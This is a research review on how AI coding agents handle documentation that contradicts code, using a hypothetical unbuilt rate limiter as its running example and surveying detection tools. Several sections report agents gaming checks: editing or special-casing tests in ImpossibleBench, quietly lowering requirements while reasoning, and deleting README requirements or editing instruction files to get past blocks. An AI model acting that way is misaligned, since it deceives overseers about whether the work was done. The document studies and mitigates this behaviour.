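Some automated tools always change the text. *CCISolver* (2025) repairs code comments that no longer match the code. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) describes a tool that treats the code as correct and rewrites a function's description wherever the two differ. This makes sense for stale comments, since documentation usually comes after code, as *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* observed. But given the RateLimiter stub, such a tool might replace "Limits requests to RATE_LIMIT per minute" with "Allows every request". The new comment would be accurate, but only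 the class's name would still indicate that it was meant to limit requests.

### Which side agents have changed in experiments

The closest experiments suggest that agents do not tend to close the gap by changing the document. The agents that Xu and Wu tested mostly sided with an outdated instruction file. Codex sometimes rewrote working code to match the file, so it was clearly not choosing the shortest edit. In one reply, Claude Code listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise report that in 39 trials no agent removed the conflict by editing.

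However, these agents were adding features, and nobody had asked them to resolve a mismatch. Xu and Wu measured the Python code and the final replies, but not edits to the instruction file. Both experiments also used rules rather than claims about features.

Models asked to write the text sometimes do the reverse and fit it to the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied formal specifications, which state a program's requirements precisely enough for another program, a verifier, to check the code against them. Given a requirement in plain language and a faulty implementation, models sometimes wrote a specification that matched the fault, so the verifier accepted the faulty program. These false acceptances were much rarer than specifications that failed verification, but more of them came from copying the code's error than from writing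 a specification that was too weak.

These results may differ because a model adjusts whatever it has been asked to produce and treats everything else as fixed. If so, the same agent would change the document when told to "fix the README" and the code when told to "fix the rate limiting." This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and tasks. Ghimire and Damian suggest a more direct test, in which researchers give agents a written rule that the code already breaks and record whether the agents follow the text, the code or neither.

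People also change the document. In an industrial study that Ghimire and Damian cite, teams had removed fewer than half of the violations of their planned architecture four months after they were detected, and architects often changed the plan instead of the code.

### Lowering the requirement without editing it

An agent can also make a document-side fix in its reasoning, without touching any file. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe agents that consider a design that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't for a reason they find acceptable. They identify four types of reason, each of which could apply to the rate limiter:

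- **Reinterpretation:** "Requests are limited" could mean that the server can handle only so many.
- **Narrowed scope:** nobody will ever send this service 100 requests in a minute.
- **Lowered standard:** counting the requests and logging a warning is good enough.
- **Perceived conflict:** refusing requests would conflict with the requirement to answer every client.

In a real example, an agent had to write a function that repairs failed fields in a record "while preserving structured fields", the ones that had already converted correctly. The agent chose a design that could overwrite those fields. In its reasoning, it described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its code failed two of the 69 tests.

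Just before the agent writes code, Wang and Zhang ask it to act as an adviser to the people who wrote the task and to report where it has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. They then tell the agent that the task will not change and ask it to check each reported choice against the task description. With GPT-5.6-Luna, this raised the share of 113 tasks solved in a single attempt from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs.

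The adviser role seems to matter. In a one-run comparison, the agent solved 49.6% of the tasks with the full method and 43.4% when asked the same question without the role, the same as the unmodified agent. The difference is only seven tasks, so the comparison needs repeating. Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent doesn't regard a choice it has accepted as a mistake, so asking it to find mistakes won't reveal that choice. If so, a user might learn more by asking "What would the README have to say to match your code?" than by asking "Did you make any mistakes?"

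### When tests contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives further indirect evidence. The researchers changed the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. The researchers told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent that did so would fail, so they counted every pass as cheating.

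GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects when the tests contained one wrong expected value, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of small, self-contained problems with one wrong value. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

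On small problems with contradictory tests, asking GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%. On the larger tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

These results show that some agents will change the standard used to judge them when they can't meet it honestly, even after being told not to. They give little evidence of how often an agent would delete the RATE_LIMIT sentence. The tasks were impossible by design, whereas an agent can build a rate limiter. A failing test also puts pressure on an agent that a false sentence in a README does not. Restoring an altered test to its correct value would have counted as cheating, although correcting a mistaken README is often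 right. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

*SpecGuard* (2026) checks whether a task's description and tests can both be satisfied before the agent starts, and it detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts in altered tasks. It would not help with the rate limiter, where a test and the README could agree and only the code is missing. Updating tests that a code change has made obsolete is a normal part of maintenance, and *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines how well agents do it.

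### How agents respond to correction

Telling an agent that its work is wrong helps it repair the code, though often not completely. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models series of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last, and checked the results with tests the agents could not see. Without feedback, the models repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 28–60% after a single message that verification had failed. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of failed requests repaired after the message, with a tenth to a third in its introduction and a third to a half later.

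A specific correction works better than a general one. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the general message for three rounds. Telling an agent "There is no rate limiting" should therefore help more than telling it "This is wrong".

Repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of series in which the agent broke a test that had passed earlier. Mistaken corrections did little harm by themselves. Two models that were wrongly told their code had failed left it working about 98% of the time, so a user who overlooked an existing limiter would probably not cause an agent to break it.

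Agents in this experiment could not pass the hidden tests by rewriting a document. The results therefore show how well agents repair code after a correction, but not whether they would choose to repair it if they could edit the README instead.

Tang and colleagues studied real sessions but didn't record whether each fix changed the code or a document. Only 9.3% of the episodes in their data, or 1,504, ended with a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. The 91.5% figure is high partly because the study counted an episode only if the developer had objected or corrected something.

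### Deciding which side to change

The text should change if it was wrong about what the software was meant to do. The code should change if the text correctly recorded what somebody with authority over the project wanted. The rate-limit sentence could fall on either side, depending on where it came from:

| What the owner or the project's history reveals | What should change |
|---|---|
| An agent invented the limiter and nobody wants it | The text |
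| The service has a limiter, but the owner chose 200 and the README says 100 | The text |
| A programmer deliberately removed the limiter | The text |
| A programmer removed the limiter by accident | The code |
| The owner asked for the limiter and the agent never built it | The code |
| Nobody asked for it, but customers chose the service because of the README | The owner must decide |
| Nobody knows where the sentence came from | Ask before removing it |

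The two removals show that fixing a stale claim can mean changing either the document or the code. For the customers, the sentence has become a promise, even though an agent invented it. If the owner decides not to build the limiter, somebody should tell the operators who already rely on it that it does not exist.

An agent can look for the answer in the original request, the list of open issues and the commit that added the sentence. In a new session it may have only the commit, which is a good reason to ask the user.

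A false statement isn't always safe to delete. In one of Ghimire and Damian's examples, a project banned an interface library it was phasing out while its code still imported that library 132 times. By the time of the study, the number had fallen to 74. Deleting the rule because the code didn't yet follow it would have removed the instruction partway through the phase-out.

Ghimire and Damian recommend that such rules state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The README could likewise mark the limit as planned and warn that the service currently accepts every request. An agent can make this edit at once and then build the limiter, so that the README doesn't mislead operators in the meantime. It would be a mistake to treat the missing feature as dealt with once the README is corrected.

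### What a silent edit removes

Suppose the owner asked for the limiter in a conversation that no longer exists, and the README is the only written record of the request. An agent notices the mismatch, deletes the sentence and describes the commit as "Update README". A reviewer who compares the README with the code will find nothing wrong. The old sentence is still in the project's history, but no one will look for it unless they suspect it existed.

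The next agent can't recover the requirement from the code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents that had only the code with agents that also had a written description. The description helped only when it contained an intention or rule that agents couldn't get from the code. It made no difference when it restated what they could already read, including in a real 423-line file.

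If an agent tidying a project's documentation deletes every sentence the code doesn't support, it will remove some of the most valuable sentences along with the false ones. A sentence that records an unbuilt requirement looks like an error because the code doesn't contain the same information, which is also why the sentence is useful. Sentences that repeat the code rarely conflict with it, so they would mostly be kept, even though they are of little use to an agent.

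*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns instruction files into automatic checks and blocks actions that fail them. A blocked action means either that the agent was wrong or that the instructions need updating, and the paper argues that both outcomes improve the project. That holds only if someone decides which was wrong. If an agent is allowed to edit the instructions to get past the block, the project can lose a rule its owner still wants. This is one reason to keep requirements in files that agents cannot change.

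### Specifications that change with the code

Some developers nevertheless want agents to update specifications as they work. Wattenberger (2026) argues for these living specifications in *What spec-driven development gets wrong*. She has a commercial interest in the idea, since she leads the development of Intent, a product that works this way, and the essay appears on its maker's site. She argues that people rarely keep documents up to date and that agents will confidently follow an outdated plan. Xu and Wu's experiment supports the second point.

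In Intent, an agent drafts a specification, a person edits and approves it, and the agents then record what they find as they build. Wattenberger's example is a request for a dark mode switch. An agent discovers that the project already has a component for managing themes, uses it instead of creating a new one, and updates the specification so that it reflects "what was actually built, not what was originally planned".

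That update is harmless because the user still gets the switch. If an agent skipped the rate limiter and then removed it from the specification, the document would match the code just as well. The user would then depend on the person reviewing the update to notice the missing line.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes the opposite position. It treats the specification as the main product and the code as something an agent can regenerate at any time, so reviewers should check the specification instead of every line of code. On this view, a missing limiter is always a fault in the code, and editing the specification to match would carry the omission into every later version.

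This rule protects requirements, but it works only if the specification is right. If an agent invented the limiter while drafting the specification, the next agent will build something nobody wanted. Specifications can also rest on mistaken assumptions about the existing software, as in Wattenberger's example of a ticket that wrongly assumes another system has a feature.

Each position is reasonable for a different part of a specification. Agents can safely update details of how they built a feature, such as which theme component they used, as long as they report the change. They should change what the feature must do only when the owner agrees. Some details are hard to classify. For example, whether the limit applies to each client or to all clients together may look like a technical choice to an agent, but it matters a great deal to an operator.

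A project can also start by correcting the document and switch to correcting the code at a set point. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a large change to a program of 717,000 lines. An agent first compared its own draft specification with the existing code over 14 rounds and made roughly 85 corrections to the draft, a count that is partly estimated because the records of some rounds were lost. The last round found nothing to correct, so the project froze the specification and used it as the reference for all later work, correcting the code wherever the two disagreed. This is a single case, and no person reviewed the code.

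Freezing a document doesn't by itself show whether the code follows it. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) cites an argument that review by AI is circular unless the specification can be run as a check. For the rate limiter, that check could be the test that sends 101 requests in a minute, which would still fail if an agent deleted the README sentence.

### A developer who made the READMEs true

One developer reports choosing to change the code rather than the documentation for whole projects. GrahamduesCN's undated blog post, *I Built a 'Production-Ready' AI Agent Framework. It Was a Lie*, describes an automated pipeline of 14 agents that could create and publish a software project in 65 seconds. The pipeline produced three projects, each with an impressive README and a request for donations. One advertised user accounts, Stripe payments and an AI chat interface but contained no source code. Another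 had 183 lines of broken code, and the third had a single template file.

The projects' web addresses and GitHub stars had value, so GrahamduesCN decided to keep the projects and "to make every claim true". According to the post, the first rebuilt project has more than 650 lines of code and 24 tests, and the second has more than 480 lines and 8 tests. The one that had no code now has more than 520 lines, including login and billing pages.

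The post doesn't show that every original claim came true. It refers to "the new READMEs", so the developer changed the text as well as the code. It lists a billing page but doesn't say that the page can take a Stripe payment, and it gives no test count for that project. GrahamduesCN was promoting a $19 template built on the same work, which is another reason for caution.

Nobody appears to have asked for these features before the agents documented them, so deleting the claims would also have been a valid fix. For the project with no code, an accurate README would have been almost empty.

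## Detecting claims that the code does not support

The easiest way to detect a false claim is to search the code for the names it mentions. This exposes the original RATE_LIMIT sentence, because the name appears only in the README. The search misses the false claim if the code reads RATE_LIMIT and logs the number but never refuses a request. To catch that, a person or a language model has to trace how the code uses the number, or a test has to send more requests than the limit allows.

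Researchers have measured the accuracy of several such methods, but no evaluation appears to have separately tested README claims about features that nobody built. The table gives the result each method should produce for two versions of the rate limiter, based on how the method works. Nobody has run the methods on this example.

| Method | RATE_LIMIT appears only in the README | The code reads RATE_LIMIT but refuses nothing |
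|---|---|---|
| Look up the name in the code | Finds the gap | Misses it |
| Compare one function with its comment, using a language model | Has no function to compare | Probably finds it, if the comment describes a limit |
| Generate tests from a function's comment | Has no function to test | Probably finds it, if the comment describes a limit |
| Have an agent compare the README with the project | Probably finds it | May find it |
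| Send the running service too many requests | Finds it | Finds it |

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and the rest are false alarms. Recall is the share of all false claims that it flags. A score called F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flags every claim has perfect recall, but its F1 is low if most of the claims are true.

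Precision also depends on how common false claims are. Suppose an invented detector flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and someone runs it on two sets of 1,000 claims:

| | 500 of 1,000 claims are false | 20 of 1,000 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 400 | 16 |
| True claims flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 94% | 25% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

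The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second, three out of four flags are wrong. To reach 80% precision there, it could flag no more than 4 of the 980 true claims. Real documentation is probably closer to the second column, since Ghimire and Damian estimated that only 2–4% of the paths in instruction files and READMEs were wrong. A detector tested on equal numbers of true and false claims will therefore usually raise more false alarms in practice than its published precision suggests.

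### Looking up names

The simplest detectors need no language model. *RealityLint*, by voonterr, describes one that checks a project's documentation against 23 fixed rules. The rules test, for example, whether a link leads to a real file, whether a script named in a setup command exists, and whether a stated version of a programming language matches the project's settings. The program never runs a command it finds in the documentation, and it skips any claim it can't settle from the project's files. voonterr gives no accuracy figures and describes the current version as beta software.

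One RealityLint rule checks that every environment variable explicitly named in the documentation also appears in the project's settings template, a file such as .env.example that operators copy and fill in. If the README mentions RATE_LIMIT but the template doesn't list it, the rule should flag the README. But an agent that invented the variable may have added RATE_LIMIT=100 to the template too, and then the rule would find no mismatch even though no code reads the variable. RealityLint also looks for common code patterns that read the variables, which might expose this, but not if the code reads RATE_LIMIT and does nothing with it.

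The team on an established project can save its existing findings as a baseline, so that later scans report only new ones. This spares the team a long list of old problems on the first day. However, a README claim that was never true also goes into the baseline, and later scans won't report it.

Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026), in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, measured the accuracy of a similar checker. It examines CONTRIBUTING files, which explain to newcomers how to take part in a project, along with related passages from the project's other documents. The checker splits the text into fragments and picks out eight kinds of claim, including file paths, labels for reported issues and licences. It compares these with the project's files and settings, then gives each fragment one of three verdicts:

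- Supported: every claim it checked matches the project.
- Conflicting: at least one claim clearly contradicts the project.
- Unverified: the fragment has no claim it can check, or the project's files don't settle the matter.

Across 94 projects, the checker classified 1,537 fragments that seemed checkable as supported (1,239), conflicting (37) or unverified (261). One researcher then checked 487 of these by hand and agreed with 36 of the 37 conflicts, a precision of 97.3%. The one false alarm came from a label called "GFI Claimed!", which the checker looked up without its exclamation mark. The researcher also found two real conflicts among 156 unverified fragments, which gives an estimated recall of 91.5%.

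That recall covers only the eight kinds of claim the checker has rules for, so a false sentence about a feature doesn't count as a miss if no rule covers it. Environment variables are not among the eight, so the rate-limit sentence would be unverified at best. If the README instead said, "The limiter in src/ratelimit/ allows 100 requests per minute," the checker would mark the sentence as supported as long as the folder exists, even if the code inside never refuses a request.

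Zheng and colleagues built the checker as part of a system that revises CONTRIBUTING files by removing conflicting fragments and passing the rest to a language model. In one project, the original file sent newcomers to a label, "help wanted (hard)", that did not exist. Three simpler language-model methods kept the false label, while the full system dropped it. Deleting the reference fixes the document rather than the project, which seems fine for a label. But the same step would also delete an instruction to run a script that the owner had requested and nobody had written.

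Rules can also cover claims about how code is organised, but someone must first translate each sentence into a form that a program can check. Ghimire and Damian used a language model to translate their rules about which parts of the code may use which others. An ordinary program then compared the translated rules with the code. It correctly flagged 33 rules that had been broken from the start and wrongly flagged 18 others. In 15 of those 18, the translation did not match the original sentence or left out an exception. Of 40 sampled rules that the program had passed, 5 were broken.

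Jarmak suggests further mechanical checks, such as recounting any numbers a document gives and running its commands in a clean environment. Running the commands reveals any that fail, such as a test command with an outdated path, but not a setting that has no effect, such as RATE_LIMIT.

### Asking a language model

A language model can compare meanings as well as names, but it needs careful instructions. When Xu and colleagues prompted models to find inconsistencies between a function and its comment, the models flagged nearly every function. A comment is normally much shorter than the code it describes, and the models flagged the omitted details as inconsistencies.

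DocPrism, the tool Xu and colleagues built, sorts its findings into three kinds. In an over-promise, such as the RateLimiter stub, the comment describes behaviour the code lacks. In a direct mismatch, the comment contradicts the code. In an under-promise, the code does something the comment doesn't mention. Most of the unwanted findings are under-promises.

The tool gives the model one function, its comment and a form to fill in. The model summarises the comment and the code, then answers a yes-or-no question for each kind of finding. It explains each "yes" immediately and quotes the relevant lines. Because the form asks about one kind at a time, the model doesn't have to keep three definitions in mind. An ordinary program then deletes the under-promise findings and shows the rest to a developer.

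Xu and colleagues compared this with other prompts on 52 Python functions that two of them had labelled in advance:

| Instructions to the model | Functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find inconsistencies | 94% | 0.22 |
| Quote the conflicting lines, and don't report under-promises | 98% | 0.21 |
| Label each finding by kind, so that a program can delete the under-promises | 48% | 0.32 |
| The same, after summarising the comment and the code | 39% | 0.15 |
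| DocPrism's form, with under-promises deleted | 14% | 0.77 |

The model still flagged 98% of the functions when told not to report under-promises. Deleting those reports afterwards worked better, but some got through because the model mislabelled them as direct mismatches. The form mostly fixed this problem.

The F1 of 0.77 rests on very few cases. The published figures fit a sample with six faulty functions, of which DocPrism found five while raising two false alarms. That would be a recall of 0.83, but the paper reports 0.71, which is inconsistent with its F1. The larger test, on 1,991 functions, gives better evidence about false alarms. DocPrism flagged 17% of the functions with a precision of 0.63, and the 11% error rate for code comments comes from the confirmed cases. Nobody checked the functions it did not flag, so its recall in this test is unknown.

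Switching models did not solve the problem by itself. Most of the tests used LLaMA 3.1-70B, an open-weight model, but GPT-4.1 also flagged 82–91% of functions with an ordinary prompt, compared with 17–24% when it filled in DocPrism's form. Both models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

Test data can make a detector look far better than it is. Researchers often create false comments by pairing an old comment with a newer version of the code. Xu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.83 for an earlier detector, C4RLLaMA, on data of this kind. On comments and code that appeared together in real Java projects, it flagged all 500 functions, and its precision fell to 0.08. DocPrism's precision fell less, from 0.78 to 0.58.

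About a third of DocPrism's false alarms arose because the model could not see enough code. In one case, a comment said that a function printed bug information. The function printed the result of info(), whose code the model could not see, so the model reported that the comment might be wrong.

The same limitation would apply to the rate limiter. If the comment is directly above allow(), DocPrism should flag both the stub and a version that reads RATE_LIMIT, logs it and returns True. If allow() passes the number to another function, the model has to infer what that function does with it without having its code. DocPrism also doesn't read READMEs, so it can't detect the claim if only the README mentions a limiter.

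*Dude* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that compares research papers with whole code projects. One agent extracts a claim from the paper, and another searches the code for it and returns a verdict of matched, partial, mismatch or unfound. A README could be checked the same way. If it claims that the project limits request rates, the verdict should be "unfound" if the code has no rate limiter and "partial" if the code reads RATE_LIMIT but never acts on it.

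In a preliminary test with GPT-5.4, a single agent found 58.7% of the known discrepancies with a precision of 91.5%. Several agents, searching both from paper to code and from code to paper, found 75.0%, but precision fell to 74.2%. Some false alarms came from claims too general to specify how the code should work. The agent chose one interpretation and reported a mismatch when the code followed another valid one. The same mistake could happen with a claim like "Requests are limited to 100 per minute". An agent might assume the limit applies to each client and flag a working limiter that counts all clients together.

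To reduce these errors, an agent in the system rereads the paper for more detail whenever an explanation goes beyond the text. This works better for a long paper than for a one-line README claim, because the README may not contain any more detail.

### Generating tests from the documentation

Running the code avoids some of this guesswork. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, have a language model turn a function's documentation into tests:

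1. The model lists the behaviours that the documentation describes, usually in the form "if this happens, then the function does that".
2. It writes a test for each behaviour, and CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without seeing the old one's body.
4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version. It reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

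The last two steps are there because the model sometimes writes a wrong test. A wrong test will probably fail on the new version too, so CASCADE ignores it. If a test passes on the old code but fails on the new, the new version may be faulty, and CASCADE drops the case. It also reports nothing if the tests still don't compile after three repair attempts.

In one example, a comment in a widely used Java library said that a function ignores case when it checks how a text begins, but the function is case-sensitive. The mismatch is easy to miss when reading the code because the comparison happens several calls deeper. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the comment and the function were inconsistent, it usually answered no. A test that expects the function to accept "hell" as the beginning of "HELLO World!" fails, which reveals the mismatch.

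Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on 71 Java functions whose documentation developers had later corrected, and on the 71 corrected versions. CASCADE found 15 of the 71 faults and raised 2 false alarms, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. Reporting every failed test would have found 41 faults with 27 false alarms. CASCADE's extra steps removed 25 of those false alarms but also discarded 26 real faults. The researchers intended this trade-off, arguing that developers stop using tools that often waste their time.

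Precision fell to 0.39 when only one function in ten was faulty, as expected from the invented example, but this was still about twice the precision of the next best method tested. CASCADE wrongly flagged 31 of all 814 functions that the researchers counted as correct, or 4%, but that was about twice as many as the 15 faults it found. Some of the 31 may be real faults, because the researchers assumed that the documentation for 743 of the functions was right if developers had left it alone while correcting something else in the same class.

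Results on current code were similar. For nine projects with 7,756 functions, the study lists 30 real mismatches and 44 false alarms, a precision of 41%. Much of this work used an older, weaker model. Kiecker and colleagues considered 13 of the mismatches serious enough to report, and developers have since fixed 10.

Sometimes the error was in the code. Bogus, a library that produces random data for testing, has a function that should return whole numbers from any range the user chooses. CASCADE's tests showed that the function crashed when the range began near the largest possible number. CASCADE reports only that the code and documentation do not match, so the developers could change the code.

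For the rate limiter, a generated test might set RATE_LIMIT to 3, call allow() four times and check that the fourth call returns False. The stub fails this test, and so does a version that only reads and logs the variable, because the test depends on what the function returns, not on which names it contains. If the model's own version of allow() passes, CASCADE should report the mismatch. But the model could misread a vague comment the same way in both the test and the new code, which was a common source of false alarms.

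CASCADE needs an existing function with documentation, and the original example has no limiter function. A test of the README sentence would have to start the service and send it real requests. A service with a fixed limit of 100 would pass the 101-request test while ignoring RATE_LIMIT, so a second test should set RATE_LIMIT to 20 and send 21 requests.

Timing can also cause the test to raise a false alarm. Some limiters start a new count at the beginning of each clock minute. If 50 of the 101 requests arrive before the minute changes and 51 after it, such a limiter correctly accepts them all.

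### Checking READMEs at every commit

Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, look for errors in READMEs, installation guides and similar documents each time somebody changes a project. The input is one commit, which goes through these steps:

1. A filter discards commits that are unlikely to make a document wrong. It always keeps commits that change a README or similar file.
2. One agent searches the project for facts that contradict its documentation. Another checks facts outside the project, such as whether a download link still works.
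3. A language model reviews the alerts. It removes duplicates, poorly supported alerts and problems that are older than the commit.
4. For each remaining alert, an agent writes a correction.

The researchers ran READU on 6,000 commits, 1,000 from each of six popular projects, including Linux. It raised 325 alerts, of which 244 were correct, a precision of 75%. The average commit took 47 seconds and cost less than one cent, because the filter discarded 4,196 of the commits at very little cost. Codex Review, a general code review tool, found 64 errors with a precision of 63% using the same language model.

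Baek and colleagues did not measure recall, because that would require finding every documentation error in 6,000 commits. Codex Review and another general-purpose agent together found 78 problems that READU missed, although 23 of these were typos or formatting mistakes.

Only some of the 244 errors resemble aspirational documentation. In the largest group, with 81 errors, the documentation gave values or behaviour that did not match the code. For example, one README gave a fixed setting of 30 steps for generating an image when the program's default was 9. In another 48 errors, the documentation left out a feature that the software had, which is the reverse of an aspirational claim. The study doesn't report how many of the errors, if any, described features that the software did not have.

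READU is most likely to catch a never-true claim in the commit that adds it. The filter would keep a commit that adds the RATE_LIMIT sentence to the README, and an agent would then compare the sentence with the code. If the agent misses the error, or the project starts using READU later, the review step should discard the error as an old problem. In one project, the README allowed version 16.10 of a tool but the settings required version 22, and READU rejected the alert because the mismatch was older than the commit. The review step also let through 32 old problems, which Baek and colleagues counted as false alarms, so READU may be more useful than its precision suggests for a project that wants to find old errors.

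Missing features pose another difficulty because each alert from the agent that searches the project must name both the doubtful sentence and a place in the project that contradicts it. The agent can cite the line that sets a wrong default value, but for a rate limiter that nobody wrote, it would have to cite the code that handles requests and explain that nothing there refuses one. If the code reads RATE_LIMIT, a search takes the agent to that line, but the agent must then trace the value further to discover that the code only logs it. An agent that stops at the first match will accept the README as correct.

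### Correcting the README by default

READU correctly fixed 217 of the 244 errors, or 89%. Its instructions to the repairing agent begin "Prefer editing README-like documentation files", so it normally edits the documentation and assumes that the code is right.

That assumption is reasonable for most stale claims. In Linux, a developer had deliberately renamed a field from mmap to mmap_prepare, but a guide still used the old name, so the guide needed updating. Linux's maintainers accepted READU's correction. In all, the researchers reported 66 errors to the six projects. Maintainers had confirmed 44 and fixed 26 of them by the time of the study. The other 22 were in three projects whose maintainers had not replied.

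The assumption is much weaker when a commit adds a README sentence and no code. If the owner asked for the limiter, READU would probably remove or reword the only sentence that records the request. The researchers might well count that patch as correct, because they judged whether it removed the error from the documentation. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often it was right to change the document rather than the code.

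DocPrism instead highlights the conflicting lines and leaves the correction to a developer, because Xu and colleagues argue that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the code or the documentation is wrong. This approach takes more of the developer's time, but it doesn't delete a requirement by default.

### Using the version history

Besides separating stale claims from never-true ones, a project's history can show which side somebody changed when a mismatch disappeared.

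*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) presents a simple way to track whether names in a document still appear in the code. The method extracts the names of functions, variables and other pieces of code from the document, then counts exact matches in the code at each step of the project's history. It records the count for each step, or a dash if the document doesn't mention the name at that step. The sequence 3 3 0 0 therefore describes a name that disappeared from the code but stayed in the document.

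Tan and colleagues flag a name only if its count in the code is positive at one point and zero at a later one. By this test, 28.9% of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had at least one outdated reference at the time of the study. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned the method into a tool that scans a project's documentation on every pull request. But the count for RATE_LIMIT in the original example is always zero, so the method never flags it. Tan and colleagues were looking for stale claims, and their rule avoids false alarms from words that were never names in the code.

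The same counts, interpreted differently, can identify claims that were never true and fixes made in the document. The procedure below combines this method with Ghimire and Damian's replay of commits. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure.

1. Find the commit that added the claim. In Git, the usual program for recording a project's history, the command `git log -S RATE_LIMIT -- README.md` lists the commits that changed how often the name occurs in the README.
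2. Search the code as it stood at that commit. If RATE_LIMIT is absent, the claim was probably never true. If it is present, look for a later commit that removed it, which would make the claim stale.
3. Find the commit that ended the mismatch, either by removing the name from the README or by adding it to the code.
4. List the files changed by that commit and by the rest of its pull request. If the claim disappeared and no code changed, somebody made a document-side fix.
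5. Look for the original request in the issues, pull requests and commit messages, to find out whether the owner wanted the feature.

Four possible histories of the rate limiter look like this, with one symbol for each commit:

| Counts | What happened |
|---|---|
| – 0 0 0 – – | Nobody built the limiter, and somebody deleted the sentence |
| – 0 0 2 2 2 | The README came first, and somebody added code later |
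| – 2 2 0 0 0 | Somebody removed the limiter and left the sentence, which is now stale |
| – 1 1 1 1 1 | The code has always read RATE_LIMIT, whether or not it enforces a limit |

A zero followed by a dash indicates a fix to the document. A zero followed by a positive number suggests a fix to the code, although adding a single line that reads the variable would produce the same pattern. Tan and colleagues sort repairs of outdated references similarly, by whether developers updated the code, deleted the reference or deleted the whole document.

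The counts can mislead in several ways. If the README names RATE_LIMIT but the code has a working limiter that reads MAX_REQUESTS, the zeros make the feature look missing when only the name is wrong. A comment such as "TODO: add RATE_LIMIT" adds one to the count without adding any code. An agent that softens the README to "designed to support RATE_LIMIT" leaves no dash, because the name is still in the README. And if the project's first commit contains years of earlier work copied from elsewhere, the history doesn't include the changes made before that commit.

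Checking the last row of the table requires a test of behaviour. A developer could run the 21-request test on the version that first contained the README sentence and on each version since. If every version accepts all 21 requests with RATE_LIMIT set to 20, the claim has been false from the start, even though the variable was always there. But old versions don't always run. Kiecker and colleagues found 107 functions whose documentation developers had later corrected, but could run the old code for only 71.

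## Preventing false claims and silent rewrites

The surest way to keep the RATE_LIMIT sentence true is probably to tie it to a test that the agent can't change. Written rules cost less, but agents don't always follow them. A second agent that tries out the finished software can find features that only look complete, but this costs much more. We found no controlled comparison that measures how much any of these methods reduces false documentation. The evidence for them comes mostly from developers describing their own projects, along with a few experiments on related problems.

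### Describing only what the service does now

The easiest measure against never-true claims is a rule for whoever writes the documentation. *State Current Behavior, Not Aspiration* recommends keeping current behaviour, known limitations and future plans in separate places and wording them differently. In the example, the README would state under "Limitations" that the service accepts every request. The line about RATE_LIMIT would move to a roadmap, marked as planned and linked to its tracking issue. Even labelled plans should stay out of the usage instructions, because an operator who copies settings from a table may never see a label at the top of the page.

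The rule also has a one-line version for an agent's instruction file: "State current behavior, not aspiration, because aspirational docs become false contracts." No one has reported testing whether agents follow it.

*Full Documentation Doctrine Prompt Pack*, from the same website, expands the idea into more than 30 numbered principles for large rewrites. The principles require an agent to check commands, defaults and environment variables before documenting them, and to use different wording for tested, likely and planned behaviour. When the agent hands over its work, it must separate what it ran from what it only read.

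One of these principles, that an agent should fix stale documentation, remove it or mark it for follow-up, could do harm in the rate-limit case. An agent could follow it by deleting the only record of what the owner asked for. Another principle is that an agent should trace the history of a design decision before explaining it. If the agent also searched the history before deleting documentation, it would find the commit that added the sentence, and perhaps the request behind it.

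User documentation should also be written after the code and based on it. Agents mostly write the code first already, but a stub can still mislead them, and Liu and colleagues found that they often make assumptions without reading the relevant code. To document rate limiting, for example, an agent should open the code that handles requests, find the line that refuses one, and describe what that line does. If there is no such line, there is no rate limiting to document. A programmer who likes to write the README first can keep the draft on a separate branch until its examples run.

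### Attaching a test to each claim

A reader can't easily repeat the agent's search through the code, but anyone can rerun a test. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes a workflow at the software company Salesforce that links every requirement to one:

1. Before any coding, the agent writes a specification with success criteria, assumptions and open questions.
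2. The agent turns the success criteria into tests.
3. It runs the tests and confirms that they fail for the expected reason.
4. It writes the minimum code that passes them, then runs the project's other tests and a full build.
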